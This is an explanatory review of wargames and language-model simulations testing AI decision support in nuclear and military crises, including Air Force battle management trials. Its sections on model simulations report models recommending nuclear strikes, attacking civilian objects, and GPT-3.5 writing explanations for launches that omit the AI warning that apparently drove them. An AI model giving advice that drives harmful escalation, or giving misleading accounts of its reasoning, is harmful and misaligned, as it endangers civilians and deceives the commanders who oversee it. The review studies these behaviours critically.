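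Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of Our State, with roles such as head of state and defence minister. Its neighbour, Other State, had equal forces. In the first crisis, Other State stirred up an uprising in a border region of Our State, declared that it now ruled the region and threatened to defend it with nuclear weapons. In the second, it invaded Our State and was considering a nuclear first strike.

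Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned each team one of four combinations of cyber strengths and weaknesses. Some teams learned that they had access to Other State's nuclear command network, the system through which leaders receive warnings and send launch orders. An attack had "a high probability of success" and would stop Other State from launching, though nobody knew for how long. A second group learned, in nearly identical words, that Other State could do the same to them. The remaining teams had both the access and the vulnerability, or neither.

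| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used the cyber weapon in the second crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

Fear of losing the command network didn't lead teams to strike first. The teams with only a weakness in that network were the least likely to go on nuclear alert in the second crisis, and none of them used nuclear weapons. Many of their players said the weakness had made them more restrained, in some cases because they doubted that their own missiles would launch.

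The result on nuclear use is unlikely to be due to chance. Roughly ten teams used nuclear weapons in the second crisis, and all of them had the cyber weapon. If half of all teams had the cyber weapon and it had no effect on nuclear use, the probability that all ten would have it is about one in a thousand (0.5¹⁰). The difference in alerts in the first crisis is much less certain, because chance could easily produce a gap of 10 or 13 percentage points with this many teams.

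The cyber weapon also encouraged counterforce attacks, which aim to destroy or disable a rival's nuclear forces. In the second crisis, 43 teams planned such attacks, and only four of them did so without a cyber attack on the command network. One team intended to disable the network, destroy Other State's nuclear weapons with conventional strikes, retake the lost territory and then force Other State to surrender. Each step depended on the one before, and the plan allowed little chance for Other State to do anything unexpected.

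Even in the second crisis, only 9% of teams used nuclear weapons. One player who pushed to use them reported being "overruled and impeached" by the rest of the team.

### Confidence or overconfidence?

Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in the cyber weapon encouraged these attacks. But the briefing had told those teams that the weapon would probably work, so a team that relied on it was partly believing the briefing. And because no umpire decided whether the attacks succeeded, nobody can compare the players' confidence with what would have happened.

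The second crisis provides better evidence of overconfidence. Just over 30% of the teams *without* the weapon included a cyber attack on Other State's nuclear command in their plans, and several made it the centre of their strategy. They had no information suggesting that they could carry one out, so their confidence came from what they already believed before the game.

Teams also seem to have underestimated how the other side might respond. Many players thought the cyber attack was less escalatory than bombing, partly because it was covert, and chose it for that reason. But one team that feared such an attack ordered its local commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if anyone successfully attacked its command network. If a team that chose the cyber attack had faced this one, the attack could have triggered a nuclear launch. This would be inadvertent escalation resulting from an illusion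 of control over how the enemy would interpret the attack.

Other teams with a weakness wanted to automate their nuclear response or give local commanders advance authority to launch. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders", after the Soviet system of that name. Such orders make it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation, but also for leaders to prevent a mistaken launch. The teams gave up some actual control over when their weapons would fire to feel more certain of retaliation.

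### Why uncertainty calmed one game and not the other

In the CSIS games, players who were uncertain about Purple's AI responded more forcefully, while in the cyber games, teams that were uncertain about their own command network were more restrained. Both results can be right because the uncertainty was about different things. Leaders who doubt that their own missiles will launch have an extra reason to avoid a nuclear war, while leaders who can't tell how a rival makes decisions may send a stronger signal for fear that the rival will miss a mild one. The cyber games had four times as many teams as the CSIS games had players, so their result deserves more weight if later research finds that the two conflict.

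The two series also lead to different recommendations. CSIS wants states to reduce uncertainty by learning more about each other's AI, while Schneider and colleagues want states to make their nuclear networks more resilient, partly to make attackers less certain of success. A government could do both by explaining how its software fits into its decisions while hiding the technical details that an attacker would need.

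### What carries over to AI

Decision support could have the same effect as the cyber weapon if it convinced leaders that they could find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces. Suppose a rival has 40 mobile missile launchers and a planning system reports a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 40 is only 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, and on average two launchers will survive. Even at 99% for each launcher, the chance of destroying them all is only 67%. A display that showed the chance of destroying all the launchers, instead of the chance for each one, might make the same attack look much less attractive.

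A government that fears an attack on its communications might also want to automate its response with an AI system that can act without them. It would then have to rely on that system to recognise a false alarm.

The comparison with AI advice has limits. Players received the cyber weapon as a fact in their briefing, whereas a commander has to decide whether to believe an AI assessment. The experts Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg surveyed were wary of using force based on such an assessment. The cyber weapon was also a real advantage within the game, so it may have made some boldness reasonable. To test whether AI creates an illusion of control, researchers would need to give some teams software that adds no useful information and see whether they become bolder.

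### An AI defence system in the Taiwan Strait

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave the players' own side an AI system. It mainly compares experts with language models playing the same game, but the human results are useful on their own. The conference version has 107 experts in 21 teams, and an expanded version has 214 experts in 48 teams, including the original 107 experts.

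The teams played senior American officials advising the president on a standoff near Taiwan in 2026. Small Chinese militia boats were crowding a US aircraft carrier group and had shot at a helicopter. American crews were overworked and struggling to interpret their orders. The carrier group's commander asked for permission to switch on a new AI system that could identify threats, choose targets and fire. The system could also choose targets but leave the decision to fire to a person, which would make it a kind of decision support system.

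Lamparth and colleagues randomly varied two parts of the briefing. The first gave the system's accuracy at assessing threats in tests, as either 70–85% or 95–99%. In the second, some teams read that the crew had basic computer training and that only some crew members had used the system. Others read that the crew was well trained and that the system had been tested in stressful conditions much like the current ones. All the teams read that full automation would make the ships 25–30% more effective in combat.

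Neither the accuracy nor the training made a significant difference to the human teams' choices. The smaller sample had shown signs that accuracy had an effect, but they weren't statistically significant, and the larger sample didn't confirm them. A real effect usually becomes clearer as the sample grows, so this one was probably small or due to chance.

The teams had good reason to care about accuracy, because the scenario later describes hundreds of incidents over three days. If there were 300, a system with 95–99% accuracy would misjudge 3 to 15 of them, and one with 70–85% accuracy would misjudge 45 to 90. Some of these mistakes would be missed threats, and others would be attacks on harmless boats. Even at 99% accuracy, the chance of making no mistakes in 300 independent incidents is about 5%.

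Perhaps the teams planned to keep a person in charge of firing however accurate the system was. A first-hand account of a later game supports this explanation. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes playing a version at Stanford University's Hoover Institution in autumn 2025, in a group of political staffers and China specialists. This time the players acted as Chinese military leaders, and they learned that their AI system was 95% accurate. According to Keating, all the groups kept a human in the loop and stuck to that decision however dangerous the crisis became.

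If most teams behave this way, they may still trust an accurate system more, as the officers in Lushenko's survey did, but the difference wouldn't appear in the orders they choose. It might appear later, when a tired officer has to approve or reject each target and decides how carefully to check it. Neither game modeled decisions at that level of detail.

### When the system fires anyway

In the second part of the game by Lamparth and colleagues, the president turned on full automation regardless of what the team had recommended, and a US destroyer killed Chinese fishermen by mistake. In Keating's game, the Chinese system malfunctioned and killed Americans even though the players had insisted on giving the final order to fire. The games show what teams want to do after an AI system has acted against their wishes, but not whether a human in the loop would have prevented the accidents, because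 the organisers had written them into the story.

The teams' responses depended on how China behaved after the accident, but not on the details about the AI system's accuracy or the crew's training. In one version, China called for calm and withdrew its boats. In the other, it claimed control of the sea and air around Taiwan, and American intelligence reported a secret speech by Xi Jinping saying that the time was right to take the island. Experts may give more weight to a rival's intentions than to the specifications of their own equipment.

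Teams also tended to behave consistently. Those that chose aggressive actions in the first part did so again in the second 94% of the time, compared with 65% for teams that had started with de-escalation. Lamparth and colleagues counted many cautious actions as aggressive, including gathering foreign intelligence and keeping both targeting and firing in human hands, so these figures are less alarming than they sound. But they suggest that a team's attitude to force carries over from one decision to the next. A study of AI advice would need enough teams to separate the effect of the advice from these differences between teams.

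The players had authority to advise but little actual control over the outcome. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed them before and after the game, mainly about their background and expertise, but report no measure of how much control they felt, so it is unclear whether the players noticed how little they had.

### A nuclear crisis in three rounds

The European Leadership Network workshop that Pogrebna and Paul describe dealt with control and bias more directly. The participants came from the network's group for younger leaders and included military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. They worked through a nuclear crisis on a prototype "digital twin", a computer simulation of the setting in which leaders would make decisions.

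Participants named seven biases that they considered especially dangerous in a nuclear crisis:

| Bias | What a leader might believe |
|---|---|
| Illusion of control | We can raise the pressure a little and lower it again whenever we like. |
| Inherent bad faith | The enemy's offer to talk must be a trick. |
| Peaceful defensive images | Our missiles are defensive, but the same missiles on the other side are a threat. |
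| Perceptual biases | The blurred part of the satellite picture probably shows what we expected. |
| Interpersonal biases | The most senior or confident person in the room must be right. |
| Overconfidence | Our judgement is sound and our warning systems work. |
| Worst-case thinking | We have to act as if the worst explanation were true. |

The illusion of control appeared in discussions before the simulation began. Participants said things such as "we know where the red lines are" and expressed confidence that experienced leaders with good data and procedures could avoid an unintended war. The illusion can therefore come from trust in institutions and plans, even without AI, and software that produces precise recommendations could then strengthen it.

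One participant worried that a low AI estimate of risk would invite riskier moves. Even an accurate estimate could cause this problem. Suppose software correctly puts the chance of war at 5% if both sides stay where they are, and a leader who finds that reassuring moves missiles closer to the border. The 5% no longer applies, because it assumed that neither side would move. To be useful, the software would have to estimate the risk of each option the leader was considering.

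Participants also described selective trust. Groups took AI output that fitted their expectations as support, and tended to put aside output that contradicted those expectations. One person said, "It confirmed what we were already thinking". Few thought to ask what the model's assumptions were, what data it lacked or how they would spot a mistake in it. Participants expected leaders who felt unsure of themselves to lean on the system instead, which fits the experiments in which people followed advice more when they were uncertain.

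The timing of the AI's output could matter as well as its content. Several groups imagined alerts and new predictions interrupting a discussion and setting its pace. A staff that was about to consider a diplomatic message might turn to an updated threat score instead, even if the score had hardly changed.

### AI as a "bias modulator"

Pogrebna and Paul call AI a "bias modulator", meaning that it can strengthen or weaken human biases. It can strengthen them by presenting a guess as a precise number or by repeating what the group already believes. It can weaken them by revealing hidden assumptions, suggesting other explanations or showing how uncertain an estimate is.

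This is sensible, but any result would fit it, because bias can only rise, fall or stay the same. The idea becomes useful once someone predicts when each effect will occur. One such prediction, suggested by the workshop, is that systems that explain their assumptions will correct bias more than systems that show only a score. Researchers could test this by giving some teams a risk estimate with its main assumptions and giving other teams only the estimate. If the prediction is right, the teams that see the assumptions should reject more wrong estimates without rejecting more correct ones.

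### Why the order of the rounds matters

Every group at the workshop played the same crisis three times. In the first round they had ordinary intelligence and diplomatic options. In the second, the organisers added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. In the third, they kept these and added an AI tool that warned groups where bias might be affecting a decision but didn't recommend what to do.

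Every group played the rounds in this order, so the organisers couldn't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of practice. Pogrebna and Paul don't publish figures comparing the choices in each round, but suppose, for illustration, that six groups out of ten chose to strike in the first round, five in the second and two in the third. The warnings might have calmed them. However, by the third round they would also have seen the crisis twice and learned where a strike led, and they might have been tired or keen to try something new.

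The usual remedy is to vary the order of the three rounds. If groups do better with the warnings in all six possible orders, practice can't be the whole explanation. For a crisis like this, giving each group only one version would be better still, because players can't forget what they learned the first time.

The rounds also didn't isolate the effect of AI advice. The second differed from the first in several ways, and the third kept those changes and added warnings about bias. The simulation included a tool that displayed predictions and threat levels, but the organisers didn't compare groups with and without it.

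Participants' own accounts can't fill this gap. The organisers had asked them to look for bias, so they were likely to find some, and the bias blind spot may have kept them from noticing their own. Much of the discussion was also about how real leaders might behave rather than what the participants had just done. The report's summary says trust in AI "was shown to be highly selective", but the evidence for this is mostly people's impressions.

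Those impressions are still useful. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a game played only once or twice is valuable partly because it shows how and why players reach their decisions, so the discussion afterwards is essential. The workshop gives researchers specific behaviour to look for, such as whether a group asks about a model's assumptions only when it dislikes the answer.

### Games in which the players have AI support

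Few games from 2025 and 2026 have let players use AI advice themselves. Parakh and Feigh's naval video game did, but the participants weren't officers and had only 30 seconds for each decision. Moving ships under that time pressure is very different from judging how a nuclear rival will react.

Other recent exercises with more senior participants tested something else. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) describes a workshop with more than 60 officials, technical experts and others. (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications.) Participants did not use AI to make decisions, but discussed what its use in warning, targeting and decision support would mean in four imaginary worlds, ranging from an AI arms race to one where AI made nuclear relations more stable.

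*Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes an Arctic wargame in which AI played Russia against human players representing NATO. Unlike the script in the CSIS games, an AI opponent can react to what players do, so players could learn when they had misjudged a rival. But different teams might then face different Russian responses, which would make the teams harder to compare.

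Whyte's simulations came closest to comparing perceived control with and without AI, since some professionals had AI decision support and others had no AI, but Whyte studied hesitation and uncertainty instead. The wargames Rautenbach has called for could make that comparison by measuring perceived control in teams with and without AI support.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 20% of teams without AI order a strike, and AI support raises that to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 80 teams of each kind. With five people per team, that is about 800 players, compared with the 580 that Schneider and colleagues recruited for a series lasting two years. Researchers could start with a game they already run regularly, such as Hoover's Taiwan game, by giving a random half of the new teams an AI adviser and asking about control in the survey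 after the game.

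## Simulations played by language models: is the advice itself unbiased

A commander's belief that AI removes bias is a claim about the software's advice, so researchers can test it without a commander. They describe a crisis to a language model, ask it to choose a response, and repeat this many times. These tests show that the advice is far from neutral, though they can't show whether an officer would follow it. The same model may almost never use nuclear weapons in one test and launch them every time in another.

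The newest models in these tests are GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro. No published test appears to cover models released in late 2026, which may behave differently. Results for GPT-4 and other models from that period are now mainly of historical interest.

### Detecting bias without a right answer

Measuring bias normally requires a correct answer to compare with, and nobody has one for a nuclear crisis. Researchers can instead change something that shouldn't affect the advice and see whether the advice changes. If a model launches nuclear weapons in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese, at least one of those rates is wrong by 20 percentage points or more, whatever the right rate is.

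*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports exactly these results for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model advised Alpha, a country with nuclear weapons, in the last round of a contest with Beta, which had none. Launching guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation, and the prompt didn't mention civilians or morality. These figures come from a version in which Alpha was so far ahead that it would have won without launching. Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch rate also fell, from 53% in English to 13% in Japanese. Five other models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, launched in at least 79% of runs in both languages.

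The language of the model's reasoning affected the launch rate more than the language of the question. Given an English prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs when Touchent told it to write its analysis in English, in 37% when told to use Japanese, and in 40% with no language instruction. A staff officer could easily add "write out your analysis in English" without suspecting that it might more than double the launch rate.

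The high launch rates are weaker evidence that the models are aggressive. Touchent presented the task as a game, told the models that their leadership expected to win, and made launching the surest way to win. The differences between languages are more revealing, because the strategic situation was the same in every language.

### Nuclear crises between models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and chose a public signal and a private action that didn't have to match it. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more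 severe one.

Payne reports that 95% of games saw the use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, and that 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack, the kind that could destroy a country. The models differed considerably:

| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
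| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages are consistent with 14 appearances per model, counting both sides of its game against itself, so Gemini's 7% is a single game. That game was the only time a model deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, but only because the accident rule made its already extreme choices worse.

The 95% probably overstates how often the models chose to use nuclear weapons. Payne gave each action a score and counted everything from 450 upwards as tactical use. A strategic threat scores 850, so a model that made such a threat without firing anything would count too. Claude Sonnet 4 described one of these threats as "staying below actual nuclear use". Accidents, which happened in 86% of games, may also have pushed some choices over the line. (The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds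 AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the same percentage for a different finding, that both sides made nuclear signals.)

Even when losing, no model chose any of the eight concessions available, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. This finding doesn't depend on how Payne counted nuclear use. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

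Some of the models' written reasoning resembles an illusion of control. In one game, GPT-5.2 described its planned nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited", and an accident then turned them into all-out war. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks" and made a strategic nuclear threat on the same turn. Such a caveat might reassure a commander, but it evidently doesn't mean the model has corrected for the risk.

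### Which model, and which country

CSIS and the company Scale AI have tested models on many more questions, each of them shorter. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered questions based on 151 expert-written scenarios, about half of them on escalation. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended one of five responses, from no escalation to nuclear use. The researchers varied the country the model was advising, shuffled the order of the options and asked every question five times, for about 380,000 answers in all.

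Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together made up 8% of answers from ERNIE 4.5 and 23% from GLM-4.7. Both models are Chinese, so the developer's country doesn't explain the gap. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* reported in May 2026 that DeepSeek recommended nuclear use more than 10% of the time, but the full paper, published in August, is the better source.

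A model's answers often changed when the researchers asked the same question again. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff that asks only once won't see this variation. Consistency doesn't make advice safe either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

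The advice also varied by country. On average, the models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Such differences may reflect countries' nuclear policies rather than bias, since advice to a country that has a policy of never using nuclear weapons first should differ from advice to one that doesn't. In a sample the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of this kind.

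An earlier CSIS test found a different pattern. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 400 foreign policy scenarios, and *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (2026) added a DeepSeek model. According to CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, all eight recommended more escalation for the United States, Britain and France than for China and Russia. The models were older, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the questions weren't mainly nuclear. Still, a commander can't correct for national bias by assuming that every model favours the same side on every subject.

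Qwen2 recommended escalation almost 45% of the time in the earlier test. The small version of Llama 3.1 was also among the most escalatory models, while the larger version was among the more restrained. An armed force that switches to a smaller model to save computing power may therefore get different advice about war.

The choice of model also affects the risk to civilians. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports on 90 simulated conflicts run with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models attacked civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid. Llama 3.1 made an average of 3.47 such attacks per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The models' choices also became more harmful as the crisis went on, with the average score for the civilian casualties they would cause rising from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. A test made up of single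 questions would miss this increase, and an officer who checked the software's advice carefully only on the first day might miss it too.

### How much depends on the set-up

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, with very different results:

| Test | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| Payne, games without a deadline | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of appearances |
| Payne, games with a deadline | Reached it in 100% |
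| Touchent, a contest it was already winning, in English | Launched in 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues (2026), escalation questions | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

The measures aren't identical, but that alone can't explain such large differences. Payne thinks the deadline turned a passive model into an aggressive one. That may be right, but the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so something besides the deadline could have contributed.

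League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that whether AI players escalate depends mostly on the goal they are given. They had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. The players avoided war, even after League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. When Red was told to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't rule out another explanation, that models learn to escalate from training texts full of deterrence theory. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu. League and Dawson propose running a single model a few hundred times to separate the effect of the goal from that of the menu.

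If goals do cause the escalation, the problem will persist in a real headquarters, because staffs make plans to achieve an objective and will normally give that objective to their software.

The set-up can also make a model more restrained. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reused a 2024 wargame by Rivera and colleagues in which a model plays eight countries for 14 days. Stanford HAI reports that every model in the original showed some escalation. The worst was the only one whose developer hadn't trained it on human ratings of its answers. Elbaum and Panter used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version ten times:

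| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Much less randomness in the output | 3.33 | 48% |
| An instruction to weigh goals against unintended reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| An instruction to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

Any user could add the two instructions to a prompt. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that escalation isn't a fixed property of the software. But they tested only one small model and didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so the calmer advice may not have been better.

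The scoring may also explain part of the benefit of reducing randomness. A nuclear attack adds 60 points, while the most peaceful actions subtract only 2. Random choices therefore tend to raise the average, and a more predictable model would score lower even if its usual preferences hadn't changed.

Adding sentences to the prompt can make the advice more aggressive as well as calmer. In the nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. DeepSeek-V3.2 then recommended nuclear options 8.3 percentage points more often and GPT-5.2 4.2 points more often, though most of the eight models showed no clear change. An officer who already believes that survival is at stake would naturally write that into the prompt, and might then take the model's answer as neutral support for a belief that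 had helped to produce it.

### Models compared with experts

Unlike these studies, the Taiwan Strait game by Lamparth and colleagues shows what experienced people chose in the same situations, but its models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) are now old. The researchers compared how often the models and the expert teams chose each of the game's 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference from the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The more capable models therefore behaved less like experts, though their choices weren't necessarily worse.

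The models were more cautious than the experts in some choices and more aggressive in others. In the first part of the game, all three were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to recommend letting the AI weapon select targets. When Lamparth and colleagues had the models write out a discussion between the players before deciding, the models' choices became more aggressive and closer to the experts' level.

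GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's three priorities, which were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or every player as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference. The players also agreed with one another too readily in the written discussions. Asking one of these models to argue like a sceptical general might therefore have changed the tone of its advice but not the substance.

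*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a game from December 2023 in which GPT-4 was more cautious than a human team facing the same crisis. The people playing China backed down against the humans but attacked two Taiwanese island groups, Kinmen and Matsu, when playing against GPT-4. Jaffer and Jones think GPT-4's caution may have encouraged the attack. This was a single game, and Americans played the Chinese side, so it is weak evidence about what deters China. Still, advice can be biased towards restraint too, and an opponent may exploit that bias.

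### One model reading another's warning

The thesis summarised in *AI-nuclear integration* suggests that a headquarters can't always rely on a second model to catch biased advice from the first. The student tested people and also gave the same five crises to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. In the final crisis, the indicators looked fairly calm, and neither model launched a strike when it had no AI advice. When the models received the false warning after a series of correct AI assessments, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. The GPT-4 result is less certain, because if its four launches were spread at random over its 20 runs, all four would fall in the warning group about 4% of the time.

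GPT-3.5's explanations were even more troubling. For five of its nine launches, it wrote that the early-warning data looked dangerous and didn't give the AI's warning as a reason. A commander who read this would think that a second system had independently reached the same conclusion from the data, when it had probably been influenced by the first. The student recommends running such systems without showing one the other's output, and training them differently so that they are less likely to make the same mistakes. Both models are old, and the experiment would be cheap to repeat with current ones.

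### A thousand runs of the same model

Language models can play more games in an afternoon than human teams can play in years. If a model recommends a strike in 30% of 1,000 runs, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. For 20 human teams, it would be about 20 points. The extra runs give a more precise estimate of how often that model recommends a strike, but they don't show whether 30% is the right rate or how often people would strike.

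League and Dawson compare running a biased model repeatedly to a butcher weighing a steak with a thumb on the scale. Weighing the same steak a hundred times gives a very precise weight that is still too high. In their own Napoleonic wargames, the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. More runs would only have confirmed that the model kept repeating history.

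League and Dawson also point out that human players are an imperfect standard. People differ in background and mood, and a study with a few dozen teams can't average out all of these differences. Researchers can control a model's instructions and information much more closely, and can compare several models to see where they differ. However, models trained on much the same texts may share a bias, just as a room full of American officers may. League and Dawson therefore want to check models against outside standards such as games with a known best strategy, historical crises and human play.

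### What a commander would actually see

AI Frontiers objects that leaders wouldn't let a machine decide, which is a good reason not to read Payne's 95% as a forecast of nuclear war. Computer Weekly notes that Payne didn't test how people use a model's advice. In a headquarters, a model is more likely to draft options for staff than to play the head of state.

But a model's tendencies could still affect which options the staff sees. If models that never make concessions in a game also leave them out of the courses of action they draft, every option will maintain pressure on the other side. Models can also add options that people miss. In the game Jaffer and Jones describe, GPT-4 suggested plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid that the human team hadn't considered, and the players said afterwards that they would probably have adopted many such ideas. Researchers could find out which effect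 is stronger by asking current models to draft three courses of action for the same crisis, hundreds of times, and counting how often the list includes a concession, a delay or a call to the other side.

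## Military exercises, training and rules

Armed forces also test decision support software with their own operators in exercises. The US Air Force has published figures showing that such software drafts plans quickly, and an Army corps has matched the performance of a well-known targeting cell with about a hundredth of the staff. The public accounts contain far less about whether participants trusted the software for good reasons or kept control of the decisions.

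### The Air Force's battle management experiments

In April 2025, the Air Force began a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week event in Las Vegas, teams from several companies and one military team write AI tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces in operations. The battle managers then use the tools in simulated combat. Americans took part in every event, Canadians in at least two and Britons in one. Most of the published results come from the Air Force itself, through public affairs writer Deb Henley and the officers in charge.

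In the first Air Force DASH sprint, battle managers fought a simulated battle with their usual tools, then a similar one with new software (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Later events covered other parts of the job, and in May 2026 a larger event called MASH combined three kinds of tool.

| Event | What the software did | Reported speed | Reported quality |
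|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Worked out which actions were possible, permitted and desirable | Crews with software decided seven times faster | Errors about as common as human errors |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Matched weapons to targets | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Accuracy about equal to people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Drafted courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people |
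| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time one had taken, according to one officer | No figure |

Everyone in the first sprint worked without the software before working with it, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Practice may also have affected the officer's comparison at MASH, because he compared his team's speed with its speed a week earlier. But practice is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gain, and software can list options faster than people can.

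The size of the speed gain is less clear, because two officers gave different figures. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, said the machines in DASH 2 were 16 times faster than people and produced 30 times as many solutions. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force recalled that the machines produced ten options in eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three, which makes the machines 120 times faster. They may have been describing different tools or different parts of the task.

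The general also said that the extra options "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, the software might propose a heat-seeking weapon when clouds would block its sensor. A battle manager who knows the weapon can catch that mistake if there is time to check.

AI can produce solutions faster than people can read them. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Someone reading all of one company's solutions in the same hour would have about 0.6 seconds for each. In practice, people look at the top of a ranked list, so the software largely determines which solutions they consider.

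A ranked list can also lead a person to consider more options. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needed to investigate something, he automatically thought of a reconnaissance plane, but that a space sensor might do the job without putting a crew in danger. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. Software can help most by suggesting options a person would have missed, but that person often can't check them well.

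### What 97% against 48% means

The most impressive result came from DASH 3. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people took about 19 minutes to draft courses of action and that 48% of these were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97% for the best tool. This compares the best of several tools with people overall. Henley gives no average for all the tools, no score for the best human crew and no count of the plans behind either percentage.

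Ohlund listed more caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers gave the crews an hour to solve problems outside their normal training and deliberately put them under stress. One participant was an airman with two years' training who had no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of background, but people often forgot or misremembered it under pressure. The company with the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewritten the text in a form its software could use. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

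Stress and unfamiliar problems are part of war, so it is fair for a test to include them. The data preparation is a more serious limitation, because in a real crisis people may not have time to tidy the intelligence before entering it into the software.

The two percentages also describe the plans people drafted, but a commander carries out only one. If a crew drafts three plans, each with an independent 48% chance of being viable, the chance that at least one is viable is 1 − 0.52³, or 86%. A crew that can recognise its best plan might therefore choose a viable one much more than 48% of the time.

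Someone still has to catch the mistakes of a tool that is right 97% of the time. If a crew handled 20 problems in an hour and took one plan from the tool for each, the chance of at least one faulty plan would be about 46% (1 − 0.97²⁰). People who can draft a viable plan only half the time may not be good at spotting the faulty one. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who manages the Air Force's battle management programmes, argues for narrow uses of AI because operators then have a "fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like. DASH 3 is a good test of software, but it also shows where human oversight would be weakest, because many of the people in it had no such intuition about the problems they were given.

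### What the operators felt

Henley writes that trust in AI "steadily increased" during DASH 3, but offers only participants' comments as evidence. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. Her increased trust seems sensible because she treated the plans as drafts. The Air Force could test whether such trust is calibrated by comparing operators' ratings of each tool with the share of its plans that were viable. It has an unusually good opportunity to do this because seven teams are building tools of differing quality.

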